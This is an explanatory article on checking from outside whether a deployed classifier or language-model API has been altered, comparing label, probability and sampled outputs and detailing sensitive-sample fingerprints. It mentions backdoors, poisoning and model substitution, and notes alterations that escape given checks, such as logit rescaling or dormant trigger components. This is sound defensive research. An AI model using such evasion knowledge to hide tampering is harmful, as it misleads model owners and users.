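# Checking whether a deployed model has been altered: output probabilities versus labels

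## What does it mean to check a deployed model from the outside?

Black-box integrity checking tests whether a machine-learning model running on someone else's computers is still the model its owner supplied. The person checking cannot open the model's file or inspect the machine, so they send inputs and compare the answers with those the unaltered model gives. *VerIDeep* (He, Zhang and Lee, 2018) proposed such a test for image classifiers, using a handful of specially designed pictures as the inputs. *Token-Efficient Change Detection in LLM APIs* (Chauvin, Lalanne and colleagues, 2026) applies the idea to commercial language models, monitoring them by reading a single word or word fragment per request.

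Suppose a company trains a classifier to recognise traffic signs in photographs. One example, used in experiments by He and colleagues, is a small neural network that distinguishes more than 40 kinds of German road sign and gets 95.6% of test images right. The company, called the model owner, supplies the model and knows how the unaltered version behaves. It uploads the classifier to a cloud service, the provider, which runs it and answers customers' requests. Some months later, the owner wants to know whether the provider is still running the same model. Whoever sends the test queries is the verifier. Here that is the owner, but it could also be an auditor or a paying user. The verifier compares the deployed model with the reference model, which is the copy the owner kept.

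An intruder could replace the model file during upload or break into the provider's storage, and the provider could swap in a smaller model to save money. Any unauthorised change counts as tampering, whatever the motive. In one of the attacks that He and colleagues reproduced, the altered classifier misclassified 98.6% of STOP signs, while the attacker took care to preserve its accuracy on every other sign. Testing with two ordinary photographs picked at random detected this change in only 10.6% of trials.

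### Why a file hash does not settle the matter

Software distributors handle a similar problem by publishing a hash, a short string that is computed from a file and changes if even one byte of the file changes. The owner could hash the classifier before uploading it and later ask the provider for the hash of the file in service. This works well if the provider is honest and is only worried about intruders.

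A dishonest provider can easily defeat a hash check, because nothing connects the reported hash to the model that computes the answers. The provider can keep the original file on disk, hash that file whenever the owner asks, and use a different one to answer customers. Asking for the whole model back doesn't help either, as He and colleagues point out, because the provider can return the original. *PublicCheck* (Wang, Abuadbba and colleagues, 2022) adds that a provider who vouches for its own service has a conflict of interest if it profits from the change.

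Answers to queries are evidence about the model being served only if the provider can't recognise the test queries. A provider that can recognise them can send them to the original model and everyone else's queries to the substitute. Both groups therefore require test inputs that look like ordinary traffic. Hardware attestation or a cryptographic proof of the computation could also provide evidence from the running model, but both need the provider's cooperation. Without that cooperation, the answers are the only such evidence an owner can get.

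### From weights to an answer

A neural network's behaviour depends on its weights, the numbers that training adjusts; a large model has billions of them. Given a photograph, the traffic-sign network combines the pixel values with its weights, layer by layer, and ends with one raw score for each kind of sign. These raw scores are the logits. The softmax function then turns them into output probabilities, which are positive and add up to 1:

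p_i = exp(z_i) / [exp(z_1) + exp(z_2) + … + exp(z_n)]

Here z_i is the logit of class i and n is the number of classes. If the three classes are STOP, a speed limit and a no-entry sign, with logits of 4, 3 and 1, their probabilities are about 70.5%, 26% and 3.5%. STOP has the highest probability, so it is the top-1 label. Many services return only this label.

If the first two logits were equal, the photograph would lie on the decision boundary, the set of inputs on which two or more classes tie for the highest score. Changing the weights moves this boundary. After a small shift, a picture labeled STOP keeps its label if it was far from the boundary, but may get a different one if it was close. Much of the research on checking models by their labels consists of searching for pictures close to the boundary.

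Black-box access means being able to send inputs and read outputs without seeing the weights. Papers differ on which outputs this includes. He and colleagues apply the term to services that return either probabilities or only a label. Le Merrer and Trédan (2019), in *TamperNN*, reserve it for services that return only a label, and Chauvin and colleagues call a service "grey-box" when it reveals log probabilities. Two methods described as black-box may therefore require quite different amounts of information.

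A language model works similarly, with tokens (words or pieces of words) in place of road signs. Given some text, the model computes a logit for every token in its vocabulary, softmax turns the logits into probabilities, and the service draws one token at random according to those probabilities. The service appends the token to the text and repeats these steps until the answer is complete.

A setting called the temperature controls how random the draw is. The service divides every logit by the temperature before applying softmax. At temperature 1, three tokens with logits of 4, 3 and 1 have the same probabilities as the three road signs above. At 0.5, the first token's probability rises to about 88% and the third's falls to 0.2%. As the temperature approaches zero, the leading token's probability approaches 100%, unless two tokens tie exactly for the lead, in which case each approaches 50%.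 A prompt that produces an exact or near tie is called a border input, and is the language-model counterpart of a photograph on the decision boundary. Chauvin and colleagues base their test on border inputs.

Sampling makes language models harder to check than classifiers. A single changed label suggests that a classifier has been altered, because an unaltered classifier normally gives the same photograph the same label every time. An unaltered language model can give different answers to the same prompt, so a verifier who sees only the text has to repeat the prompt and compare how often each answer appears.

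### What can change

The alterations that these tests have to catch differ a good deal in motive and size.

- An attacker who installs a backdoor, or trojan, adjusts the weights so that the model errs only on inputs containing a chosen trigger, such as a pair of glasses that makes a face classifier give every wearer the same man's name.
- In targeted poisoning, the attacker retrains the model on doctored examples until it misreads one class, such as STOP signs, and still reads the rest correctly.
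- Fine-tuning continues the model's training on new data, for good purposes or bad.
- A bit flip reverses a single binary digit in the stored weights, through a memory fault or a deliberate attack on the memory.
- Pruning deletes weights, usually the ones that contribute least, to make the model smaller or cheaper to run.
- Quantisation stores each weight with less precision, for instance in 8 bits where the original used 32, which cuts the file to a quarter of its size.
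- In a substitution, the provider answers with a cheaper model, either for all requests or, in the case that *API-TAIL* (2026) addresses, for only a fraction of them.
- A changed system prompt, the standing instructions that a language-model service places before the user's text, alters the answers and leaves the weights untouched.

Several of these changes are hard to notice because whoever makes them wants ordinary performance to stay the same. Le Merrer and Trédan examined a publicly available face classifier that other researchers had backdoored, which reportedly lowered its accuracy by 2.35% on average. Compression can reduce accuracy even less. He and colleagues cite a version of VGG-16, a standard image classifier, that takes up one forty-ninth of the storage and loses 0.33% in accuracy. An owner would need thousands of ordinary photographs to detect a difference that small by counting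 mistakes.

A detected change is not necessarily tampering. As He and colleagues concede, their method cannot separate a malicious change from a legitimate update, so the owner has to prepare a new test after every update. This distinction is harder to make with language models. According to *API-TAIL*, honest providers of the same model also differ in temperature, default system prompts, penalties for repeated words and whether they exclude unlikely tokens from the draw, mostly without documenting these settings. Chauvin and colleagues add that the graphics processor and its software version can also affect outputs. The verifier has to decide beforehand which of these differences matter, because a test that reacts to all of them will also react to a provider's routine maintenance.

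### Fingerprints that should break and fingerprints that should last

An integrity fingerprint is a verifier's test set together with the expected answers. In the notation of He and colleagues, it is a list of pairs (v, f(v)), where v is a test input and f(v) is the reference model's output for it. The verifier sends each v to the deployed model and compares the output with f(v). If the model is a classifier that returns labels, a single mismatch shows that it has changed. The designer therefore makes the fingerprint fragile, picking the inputs so that even a slight change to the weights alters at least one answer.

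The word "fingerprint" also has a nearly opposite use. An owner who suspects that a competitor has stolen its model wants to recognise the copy even if the competitor has modified it to hide the theft. *Copyright Protection for Large Language Models* (2025), a survey of such methods, lists continued fine-tuning, quantisation, pruning and merging with other models as changes an ownership fingerprint has to withstand. With the scheme in *From Bits to Beliefs* (2026), the owner's identifying code remained almost fully readable in the model's answers after fine-tuning on three sets of instructions, and it also survived moderate pruning.

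That durability makes an ownership fingerprint useless as a tamper alarm. If a provider fine-tuned the model, the owner could still read the same code and would not notice the change. Work on watermarks, which an owner deliberately trains into a model, has clearer terms for the two purposes. *Trigger-Based Fragile Model Watermarking for Image Transformation Networks* (2024) contrasts robust marks, for proving ownership, with fragile ones, for verifying integrity. Because a high score for one purpose is a failure for the other, it helps to check which one a "fingerprinting" paper means.

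### With and without the reference model

An owner who has kept the original model has only black-box access to the deployed copy, but can use the original to prepare the test. Unlike an outsider, the owner can inspect the original's weights and search for the inputs whose answers depend on them most strongly. The owner can also compute the correct answer to any new test input.

Wang and colleagues give customers part of this advantage. In their scheme, the developer gives the model to an independent server, which generates a large pool of test inputs and records the reference answers. A customer gets a small set from this pool, about seven inputs in their experiments, and uses it only once, so the provider gains little by memorising it. They call this public verification, as opposed to private verification, which only the developer or another trusted party can do.

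Most users of a commercial language model have neither the weights nor a trusted server, but they can keep a record of earlier answers. In the setting Chauvin and colleagues study, the user queries the service, returns later with the same prompts, and asks whether the model still has the same parameters. This comparison can only detect changes made after the first queries. If the provider had already swapped the model by then, the substitute becomes the reference, and the user will find no change as long as it stays in place. *What the Middleman Delivers* (2026) describes border-input tracking as detecting changes from a baseline without establishing which model the baseline was.

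Working out which model a service runs is a separate task, usually called model identification. Its methods match the service's answers to a list of known models. They are often designed to ignore small variations so that a lightly modified model still gets the right name, whereas a check for changes has to detect those variations.

### Counting the errors

A verifier can miss a change or report one that never happened. Suppose the owner tries out a test on local copies of the model. The test uses ten inputs, and its score is the number of answers that differ from the recorded ones. Four altered copies score 2, 4, 5 and 7. The unaltered model, tested four times, scores 0, 0, 1 and 3 because its answers fluctuate slightly.

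If the owner flags a model as altered at a score of 2 or more, the test catches all four altered copies. This gives a detection rate of 100% and a missing rate, the share of tests on an altered model that fail to detect the alteration, of zero. But the test also flags the unaltered model in one run out of four, a false-alarm rate of 25%. Raising the threshold to 4 eliminates the false alarms but lowers the detection rate to 75% and raises the missing rate to 25%.

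Because the rates depend on the threshold, researchers often report the AUC, which summarises all thresholds. It is the probability that a randomly chosen altered case scores above a randomly chosen unaltered one, with ties counting as half. The example has 16 pairs, and the altered copy scores higher in 15 of them (in the other, it scores 2 and the unaltered copy scores 3), so the AUC is 15/16, or about 0.94. Guessing would give an AUC of 0.5, and a perfect test would give 1.

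If the unaltered model always gives the same answer to the same input, false alarms cannot occur. He, Zhang and Lee claim a guaranteed false-alarm rate of zero for this reason in *Sensitive-Sample Fingerprinting of Deep Neural Networks*, and Le Merrer and Trédan reason the same way about deterministic classifiers. A single changed label is then enough to raise an alarm, and the missing rate is the only error left to reduce.

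The chance of missing an alteration depends on the number of test inputs and the flip rate, which is the share of test inputs whose top-1 label changes after the alteration. If the flip rate is p and the inputs flip independently, Le Merrer and Trédan give the probability of detection with s inputs as 1 − (1 − p)^s. At a flip rate of 20%, an owner who tests ten inputs misses the alteration about 11% of the time, and needs 21 inputs to bring that below 1%. Getting below 1% takes 459 inputs at a flip rate of 1%, and seven at a flip rate of 50%.

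Independence is a strong assumption, since two similar photographs of one sign will tend to flip together and the second then adds little. Carefully selected images can also detect more changes than the formula predicts. Against the STOP-sign attack, He and colleagues report a missing rate of 12.26% with one designed image and 0.01% with three, whereas the formula gives roughly 0.18% for three. This is probably because they choose images that together activate as many of the network's internal units as possible, so a change that one image does not reveal has a good chance of showing up in another.

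## What does each form of output leave out?

The number of queries a verifier needs also depends on how much of the model's output the provider returns. He and colleagues distinguish three forms of classifier output: a probability for every class, a list of the top few labels, and the top-1 label alone. Some services also shorten the list of probabilities or round them, and language-model services usually return a token drawn at random. Each of these steps discards information, and some alterations cannot be detected from what remains.

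Suppose the reference model gives a photograph of a STOP sign a logit of 2.00 for STOP, 1.00 for a speed limit and 0.00 for no entry. For each form of output, the table shows what the verifier receives and an alteration to the model that would leave that output unchanged for this photograph.

| Form of output | What the verifier receives | What is missing | An alteration that does not show |
|---|---|---|---|
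| All probabilities | 0.665, 0.245, 0.090 | The overall level of the logits | Adding 3 to every logit |
| Top probability only | STOP, 0.665 | How the other classes share the remaining 0.335 | Swapping the other two logits |
| Probabilities to one decimal | 0.7, 0.2, 0.1 | Shifts too small to change a digit | Changing the logits to 2.10, 0.90, 0.00 |
| Ranked labels | STOP, speed limit, no entry | The gaps between the classes | Halving every logit |
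| Top-1 label | STOP | Everything except the winner | Raising the speed-limit logit to 1.90 |
| One random draw | STOP, with a chance of 66.5% | The probabilities behind the draw | Any of the above |

### From logits to probabilities

Softmax discards the overall level of the logits. Adding a constant c to every logit multiplies every exponential by exp(c), and this factor cancels when softmax divides by the total. Logits of 5, 4 and 3 therefore give the same probabilities as 2, 1 and 0. Mattei and Loureiro (2026) note in *The Well-Tempered Classifier* that the original logits therefore can't be recovered from the probabilities.

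The loss is harmless, because the gaps between the logits survive:

log p_i − log p_j = z_i − z_j

In the example, the gap between the STOP and speed-limit logits is the logarithm of 0.665/0.245, or 1.00. Labels, probabilities and random draws depend only on these gaps. A provider that added 3 to every logit would change the model's file, and therefore its hash, but not the answers any user gets.

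### Shortened and rounded lists

Most services don't report a probability for every token in a language model's vocabulary, because the vocabulary is too large. Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues (2025), in *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs*, queried many providers through the gateway OpenRouter. Among those that returned log probabilities, Fireworks AI and Azure gave the top 5 for each token, xAI gave 8, and the others gave 20.

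The remaining tokens form the tail. A verifier can work out the tail's total probability by subtraction, but not how that total is divided among the tokens. If a provider swapped the output weights of two tail tokens, the list for that prompt would not change. The verifier would need another prompt where either token ranks near the top to notice the swap.

Shortened lists also make answers harder to compare, because a token that ranks 20th in one answer may rank 21st in the next and drop off the list. Chauvin and colleagues replace the missing value with the lowest log probability listed in that answer. The true value cannot be higher than that, so the substitute tends to understate how far the token's probability has fallen.

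For compressed models, leaving out the individual probabilities of unlikely tokens seems to lose little information. *How Divergence Becomes Decision Flips in Compressed Language Models* (Almeida Felicio, 2026) compared the output probabilities of 19 language models with those of 802 compressed or otherwise perturbed copies. It measured total variation, which is half the sum of the absolute differences, or the amount of probability that moved from some tokens to others. Grouping all tokens outside the top 64 together understated total variation by 0.1% at the median and 7% at the 95th percentile. Services that return only 5 or 20 tokens leave out more, so the loss could be larger.

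Most language models compute their logits from a much smaller set of internal numbers, so the logits cannot vary independently of one another. *Logits of API-Protected LLMs Leak Proprietary Information* (Finlayson, Ren and Swayamdipta, 2024) describes this property and estimates that OpenAI's gpt-3.5-turbo uses about 4,096 such numbers. The property helps explain why the tail rarely moves alone. A change in the model's earlier layers that moves the tail will usually move the top tokens too, but an edit to the output weights of a few rare tokens may not.

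Rounding hides changes less predictably. At one decimal, the reference model's probabilities are 0.7, 0.2 and 0.1. If an alteration changes the logits to 2.10, 0.90 and 0.00, the exact probabilities become 0.702, 0.212 and 0.086, and the service still returns 0.7, 0.2 and 0.1. An alteration of the same size in the opposite direction, to 1.90, 1.10 and 0.00, gives 0.625, 0.281 and 0.094, which the service returns as 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1. This change is visible because the reference model's exact first probability, 0.665, is just above the rounding cutoff at 0.65, and its second, 0.245, is just below the one at 0.25. A probability that moves by at least a full rounding step always changes the returned value, and one that moves by less changes it only if it crosses a cutoff. At two decimals, both alterations would show.

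Rounded probabilities can still be much more informative than labels. In *Stealing Machine Learning Models via Prediction APIs*, a 2016 paper on copying models from their outputs, rounding the probabilities to two or three decimals weakened the attack on softmax models, but it still did far better than an attack that used labels alone.

### From probabilities to labels

A ranked list of labels keeps the order of the classes but not the gaps between them. Suppose a provider halves every logit, so that the logits in the example become 1.00, 0.50 and 0.00. The probabilities change to 0.506, 0.307 and 0.186, but the ranking stays the same for this and every other photograph, because halving a set of numbers never changes their order.

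This alteration can matter. If a car brakes automatically only when the classifier is at least 60% sure of a STOP sign, it would have braked before the alteration, at 66.5%, but will not brake after it, at 50.6%. A verifier who sees only labels could not detect the change with any number of queries. Under the definition Le Merrer and Trédan use, labels can distinguish two models only if they label at least one input differently, and these two models label every input the same.

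Mattei and Loureiro prove that, among changes that apply one fixed linear formula to the logits, only uniform rescaling preserves the top-1 label of every input. Adding 0.5 to every STOP logit, for example, would change the label of some photographs that had been close to a tie. The result doesn't cover non-linear changes, some of which also preserve every label. Cubing each logit, for instance, keeps the whole ranking intact.

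Reducing the ranked list to a top-1 label also discards the order of the other classes. If the logits were 2.00, 1.00 and 0.95, a small change could easily swap the second and third classes but would not change the first. An alteration shows in the ranked list once it closes the smallest gap between neighboring logits, but it changes the top-1 label only if another class overtakes the first.

### How large a change has to be

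Suppose an alteration adds d_i to each logit z_i. For small changes, the derivative of softmax gives the resulting change in each probability:

Δp_i ≈ p_i (d_i − Σ_j p_j d_j)

The sum is the average change in the logits, weighted by the probabilities. A class gains probability if its logit rises by more than this average and loses probability if its logit rises by less. If every logit changes by the same amount, the bracket is zero, which is the harmless case described above. Otherwise the probabilities move in proportion to the alteration, however small it is.

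A top-1 label responds differently. It moves from class i to class j only if the new logit of j exceeds the new logit of i, which means that

d_j − d_i > z_i − z_j

The right-hand side is the margin, the winning class's lead over its rival. As long as the alteration stays below the margin for every rival, the label doesn't change.

The alteration that lowers the STOP logit by 0.10 and raises the speed-limit logit by 0.10 gives a weighted average change of about −0.042 for the photograph with logits 2.00 (STOP), 1.00 (speed limit) and 0.00 (no entry). The formula predicts that the probability of STOP falls by 0.039, while the speed limit gains 0.035 and no entry gains 0.004. The exact probabilities go from 0.665, 0.245 and 0.090 to 0.625, 0.281 and 0.094, so the approximation is good. The label is still STOP, because the speed-limit logit gained only 0.20 on the STOP logit and needed to gain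 more than 1.00 to overtake it.

For a blurred photograph with logits 1.05, 1.00 and 0.00, the same alteration changes the probabilities from 0.435, 0.413 and 0.152 to 0.392, 0.456 and 0.152. The top two logits were only 0.05 apart, so the label changes to the speed limit.

The STOP probability fell by about four percentage points in both cases, so a verifier who reads probabilities gets nearly the same signal from either photograph. A verifier who reads only labels can detect the change from the blurred photograph but not from the clear one. The choice of input can therefore matter as much as the form of output, which is why label-only tests rely on inputs near a decision boundary.

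The input also matters for probabilities, because of the factor p_i in the formula. If the logits were 8.00, 1.00 and 0.00, the same alteration would lower the STOP probability only from 99.88% to 99.85%, and a service that rounded to two decimals would return 1.00 both times. Log probabilities avoid much of this problem. The log probability of the speed limit would rise from −7.00 to −6.80, so the shift of 0.20 between the two classes would still be visible even though both probabilities barely move.

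### Margins in real models

Experiments with quantised models support the margin condition. Shewale, Kumar and Yadav (2026), in *The Vulnerability Window*, studied reward models, which assign scores to answers so that a developer can pick the better of two. They quantised these models to 4 bits and counted how often the preferred answer changed. If m is the difference between the two scores before quantisation, and quantisation adds random noise with standard deviation σ to it, the probability of a flip is

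P(flip) = Φ(−|m|/σ)

where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. To see what this implies, suppose an alteration adds noise with a standard deviation of 0.2 to the gap between STOP and the speed limit. The clear photograph, with a margin of 1.00, would flip about once in 3.5 million such alterations. The blurred one, with a margin of 0.05, would flip in 40% of them.

Shewale and colleagues tested 30 combinations of reward model and quantisation method, and found that 89% to 100% of the flips occurred where the margin was less than twice the noise. The formula overestimated the total number of flips in all 30 cases, typically by 20% to 45%. It underestimated the number for some language models used as judges, because those models also flipped decisions with margins of three to five times the noise. A small margin is therefore a good sign that an input is fragile, but inputs with large margins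 can also flip.

Language models answering multiple-choice questions behave similarly. In *Accuracy is Not All You Need*, Dutta, Kwatra and colleagues (2024) compared a 70-billion-parameter Llama 2 chat model with a 4-bit version on MMLU, a test of general knowledge. The 4-bit version changed 5.0% of the answers the original got right and 13.2% of those it got wrong. The original's top option led the next by an average of 76 percentage points when it was right and 43 points when it was wrong. Questions that are hard for a model are therefore better for detecting changes than easy ones.

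These flips can also leave the number of correct answers almost unchanged. Shewale and colleagues found that quantisation changed 119 of 2,985 decisions by one reward model with a billion parameters. Sixty went from right to wrong and 59 from wrong to right, so accuracy fell by only 0.03 percentage points. A verifier would find all 119 changes by comparing individual labels with the recorded ones, but would see almost no difference by comparing accuracy scores.

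Almeida Felicio proves that the top-1 token can change only if the total variation is at least half the difference between the two leading probabilities. The old top token's loss and the new one's gain must together cover that difference, and neither can exceed the total variation. For the clear photograph, a change requires a total variation of at least 0.21, and the alteration produced 0.04. For the blurred photograph, it requires about 0.01, and the same alteration produced 0.043.

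This result gives only a minimum, but in her measurements the flip rate was close to the average total variation, with a median ratio of 1.05 across the 802 copies. Both versions of a model received the same preceding text at every position, so an early difference could not affect later positions. If compression moves 4% of the probability at an average position, the top token changes at roughly 4% of positions. By the detection formula in the previous section, a verifier would then need to check the top token at about 113 random positions for a 99% chance of seeing a flip, if flips are independent.

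The ratio may not hold for every kind of tampering. In a later test on three other models, it fell to 0.91 for one model on computer code, and Almeida Felicio warns that fine-tuned models need separate checks. In her data, the two leading tokens had exactly equal logits at a median of 1.16% of positions, because the models computed logits in a 16-bit format with steps of 0.0625 to 0.25 between neighbouring values. Numerical noise can change an unaltered model's label there, so not every flip is evidence of tampering.

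### What a random draw costs

Language-model services that return only text withhold the probabilities and often the most likely token. Suppose a model chooses among three tokens with the probabilities from the clear photograph, 0.665, 0.245 and 0.090, and an alteration changes them to 0.625, 0.281 and 0.094. A verifier that receives one token can guess which version produced it correctly about 52% of the time at best, compared with 50% for blind guessing.

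The verifier can repeat the prompt and count how often the first token appears. If its probability is p in the reference model and q in the deployed model, and the verifier draws n tokens from each, the difference between the two observed shares has a standard error of

√([p(1 − p) + q(1 − q)] / n)

For the true difference to equal two standard errors, n must be

n = 4[p(1 − p) + q(1 − q)] / (p − q)²

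For probabilities of 0.665 and 0.625, this comes to about 1,150 draws from each model. An owner who has kept the original can compute p directly and needs only about 590 draws from the deployed model. If both models returned exact, stable probabilities, one query to each would be enough.

Two standard errors is also a fairly weak threshold. A verifier who uses it will get a false alarm in about 5% of tests on an unaltered model and miss this alteration about half the time. Detecting the alteration in 90% of tests, with the same false-alarm rate, takes about 3,000 draws from each model. Because the difference is squared in the formula, an alteration half as large needs roughly four times as many draws.

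Unlike top-1 labels, random draws let a verifier estimate the probabilities themselves, given enough draws. If the provider halves every logit, the first token's probability falls from 0.665 to 0.506. About 75 draws from each model separate these values by two standard errors, but no number of top-1 labels could reveal the change. Draws lose this advantage at temperature zero, because the service always returns the top-1 token. Even when draws reveal halved logits, the verifier cannot tell whether the provider changed the weights or doubled the temperature, since both have the same effect on the draws.

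### Why counting bits does not rank the tests

A label from a classifier with C classes is one of C possibilities, so it carries at most log2(C) bits, which is 1.6 bits for three classes and 5.3 bits for 40. A ranked list of the top five out of 40 classes can carry up to 26 bits, and a list of precise probabilities can carry many more. A label carries its maximum only if the verifier considers every class equally likely before asking.

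The limit of log2(C) bits matters most to someone who wants to learn everything about an unknown model, such as to copy it. Detecting tampering only requires a yes-or-no answer, which takes one bit. Le Merrer and Trédan describe the ideal test as one input whose label would change under any possible attack. They think such an input is very unlikely to be found with the present understanding of neural networks, but the limit does not rule it out.

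Most labels convey far less information about tampering than the limit of log2(C) bits, where C is the number of classes. Suppose a verifier thinks there is a 50% chance of tampering, and the unaltered model always returns the expected label. If tampering would change the label of a photograph with a probability of 1%, the label carries on average only 0.005 bits about whether tampering has occurred. At 50% it carries 0.31 bits, and at 100% it carries one bit. The limit is the same in all three cases because it depends only on the number of classes, so it can't be used to identify which photographs are useful for detecting tampering.

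Checking a richer form of output can also fail completely. If an attacker adds a component to the network that stays at zero until a trigger appears in the picture, the logits for ordinary photographs do not change. A verifier testing with those photographs would find no difference, even if the service returned every logit.

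## How do sensitive samples work, and how much do probabilities improve them?

A sensitive sample is an ordinary picture that the owner alters slightly so that the classifier's answer depends as strongly as possible on its weights. In the method from He and colleagues, the owner uses a formula to measure this dependence, adjusts natural photographs to increase it, and then picks a few of the resulting pictures that complement one another. The owner does all of this on the original model and sends the provider only the finished pictures, which look like ordinary requests.

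### From a change in the weights to a change in the answer

Let f_i(W, x) be the probability that the reference model gives to class i for image x, where W is the list of weights the owner wants to monitor. If an attacker changes these weights by a list of amounts Δw, the probability becomes f_i(W + Δw, x). The best test image is the one with the largest total squared difference between the old and new probabilities:

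Σ_i [f_i(W + Δw, x) − f_i(W, x)]²

The owner cannot compute this sum, because only the attacker knows Δw. He and colleagues therefore use a Taylor expansion, which approximates a function near a known point from its slopes at that point:

f_i(W + Δw, x) ≈ f_i(W, x) + g_i · Δw

Here g_i is the gradient, which lists how fast the probability of class i changes as each weight changes. The dot means multiplying each rate by the change in its weight and adding the products. The expansion leaves out terms that grow with the square of Δw, so it is accurate only for small alterations.

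The squared difference for class i is now about (g_i · Δw)². It is large if the gradient is long and points in roughly the same direction as Δw. The owner can calculate the gradient's length but doesn't know the direction of Δw, so the method uses only the length. Adding up the squared lengths for all classes gives the sensitivity of the image:

S(x) = Σ_i |g_i|²

If the gradients form a table with one row per class and one column per weight, S is the table's squared Frobenius norm, which is the sum of the squares of all its entries.

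Ignoring the direction of the weight change is reasonable for random damage. If every weight changes by an independent random amount with mean zero and variance τ², the expected squared difference is τ²S(x), as far as the Taylor expansion is accurate. It may be less reasonable for a deliberate alteration. A classifier with 40 classes has only 39 independent probabilities, while its last layer alone usually has thousands of weights. Most directions in which an attacker could move the weights therefore have almost no effect on the output for any one image, so a high sensitivity makes detection more likely but does not guarantee it.

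### What makes an image sensitive

He and colleagues monitor only the weights in the last layer. This layer computes the logits from the outputs of the units, or neurons, in the layer before it. If those outputs are h_1 to h_m, and W includes the constants that the last layer adds to each logit, the derivative of softmax gives an exact expression for the sensitivity:

S = A × Q, with A = 1 + h_1² + … + h_m² and Q = s_2 − 2s_3 + s_2²

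Here s_2 is the sum of the squared probabilities and s_3 is the sum of their cubes. A measures how strongly the image activates the neurons, and Q measures how undecided the classifier is. Q is largest, at 0.25, when two classes each have a probability of 50%. For the blurred photograph in the previous section, with logits of 1.05, 1.00 and 0.00, Q is 0.217. It is 0.152 for the clear photograph, with logits of 2.00, 1.00 and 0.00, and about 0.000004 for a photograph with logits of 8.00, 1.00 and 0.00.

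Raising the sensitivity therefore tends to move confidently classified images toward the decision boundary, even though the objective doesn't include the boundary. But an image can also become more sensitive by activating the neurons more strongly, without getting closer to a tie. This probably explains why the test images that He and colleagues generated for a face classifier in their preprint were brighter than the originals, with many pixels at the maximum value of 255. The classifier had only one layer, so the pixel values themselves took the place of h_1 to h_m.

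### Searching for the image

The owner starts with a natural photograph, computes how S would respond to a small change in each pixel, and moves all the pixels a small step in the direction that increases S. The owner then resets any pixel outside the valid range of 0 to 255 to the nearest limit. He et al. repeat this procedure, called projected gradient ascent, up to 1,000 times, but stop earlier if the image differs too much from the original. Each image took 3.2 seconds on average on a server with one Nvidia 1080 Ti graphics card.

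Limiting how much a test image can differ from the original photograph keeps it inconspicuous but lowers the sensitivity it can reach. When He and colleagues removed the limit for a demonstration, sensitivity rose far above that of the original photograph and then levelled off, while visible artefacts built up in the image.

To make a sensitive sample, the owner searches for an image for which the model's answer will change if its weights do. Attackers use a similar search to make adversarial examples, which are images altered slightly so that a classifier gets them wrong. In the preprint, photographs with simpler changes, such as added noise, rotation or distortion, revealed the trojan more often than unaltered photographs did, but less often than sensitive samples.

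### Choosing images that work together

Testing a model with a single image misses some changes, because many neurons output exactly zero for any given image. Each weight in the last layer multiplies the output of one neuron. If that output is zero, an attacker could change the weight by any amount without affecting the label or the probabilities for that image.

To reduce these blind spots, He and colleagues select images using a method they call maximum active-neuron cover. The owner generates a pool of sensitive samples, 500 in the conference paper, and records which neurons each one activates. The owner first picks the image that activates the most neurons, then repeatedly adds the one that activates the most neurons not yet covered. Picking one image at a time does not always give the best possible set, but finding that set would take too long.

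Selecting images for coverage matters most when the fingerprint is small. He and colleagues report in the preprint that two images selected this way detected practically every trial of the STOP-sign attack, compared with 92.9% for two picked at random from the same pool. Coverage was still incomplete with ten images for a face classifier, which activated 3,296 of 4,096 neurons (80.5%). Changes to the weights on the other 800 would not have affected any of the ten answers.

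The chosen images and the reference model's answers to them make up the integrity fingerprint.

### Detection from labels alone

He and colleagues tested the method on four kinds of alteration. The first was a trojan in VGG-Face, a 16-layer face classifier. The next two were poisoning attacks that made the traffic-sign network misclassify STOP signs, one as any other sign and the other as a 100 km/h speed limit. The fourth compressed a seven-layer classifier of small everyday images from 32 to 8 bits per weight. After retraining, the compressed classifier's accuracy was 86.94%, compared with 87.59% before compression.

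The table shows the missing rates when the verifier sees only the top-1 label.

| Alteration | 1 image | 2 images | 3 images | 5 images | 8 images |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trojan | 5.93% | 0.22% | 0.00% | 0.00% | 0.00% |
| STOP to any other sign | 12.26% | 0.04% | 0.01% | 0.00% | 0.00% |
| STOP to 100 km/h | 2.20% | 0.01% | 0.00% | 0.00% | 0.00% |
| Compression | 48.93% | 15.56% | 4.72% | 0.83% | 0.04% |

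Compression was the hardest to detect, probably because rounding moves each weight only slightly and in no particular direction, whereas the other attacks are designed to change some answers.

Ordinary photographs did much worse. To bring the missing rate down to 1%, He and colleagues needed 21 of them for the trojan, 83 and 77 for the two STOP-sign attacks, and 126 for compression. With sensitive samples, they needed two images for each of the first three and eight for compression. (The paper's figures for compression are not fully consistent, since in the table above five images are already enough.)

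Detecting compression takes 126 ordinary photographs, so by the detection formula 1 − (1 − p)^s, compression flips the label of about 3.6% of ordinary photographs. It flipped the label of a single sensitive sample in 51% of trials. By the same formula, the attack that turns STOP into any other sign flips the label of about 5.4% of ordinary photographs, and it flipped the label of a single sensitive sample in 88% of trials.

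### What probabilities add

He and colleagues also repeated the trojan test with richer forms of output. These are the missing rates:

| Form of output | 1 image | 2 images | 3 images |
|---|---|---|---|
| Top-1 label | 5.93% | 0.22% | 0.00% |
| Top-1 label with its probability to two decimals | 0.43% | 0.00% | 0.00% |
| All probabilities to one decimal | 0.21% | 0.00% | 0.00% |
| All probabilities to two decimals | 0.00% | 0.00% | 0.00% |
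| Top-3 labels | 0.00% | 0.00% | 0.00% |
| Top-5 labels | 0.00% | 0.00% | 0.00% |

Against this attack, one image with two-decimal probabilities detected changes as well as three images with labels. Adding just the top class's probability to the label reduced the missing rate for one image by a factor of about 14.

In the preprint, He and colleagues make the same comparison for the other three alterations. They report detection rates, which the next table converts to missing rates.

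| Form of output | STOP to any sign, 1 image | STOP to any sign, 2 images | STOP to 100 km/h, 1 image | Compression, 1 image | Compression, 3 images | Compression, 5 images |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Top-1 label | 12.32% | 0.03% | 2.10% | 49.71% | 4.77% | 0.86% |
| Top-1 label with its probability to two decimals | 11.24% | 0.13% | 0.00% | 50.21% | 12.06% | 1.08% |
| All probabilities to one decimal | 11.24% | 0.02% | 0.00% | 45.93% | 2.29% | 0.22% |
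| All probabilities to two decimals | 11.24% | 0.00% | 0.00% | 28.79% | 0.75% | 0.01% |
| Top-3 or top-5 labels | 0.00% | 0.00% | 0.00% | 0.00% | 0.00% | 0.00% |

The top-1 figures differ slightly from those in the conference paper. The compressed classifier was also different, and it had lost about 3.6 percentage points of accuracy.

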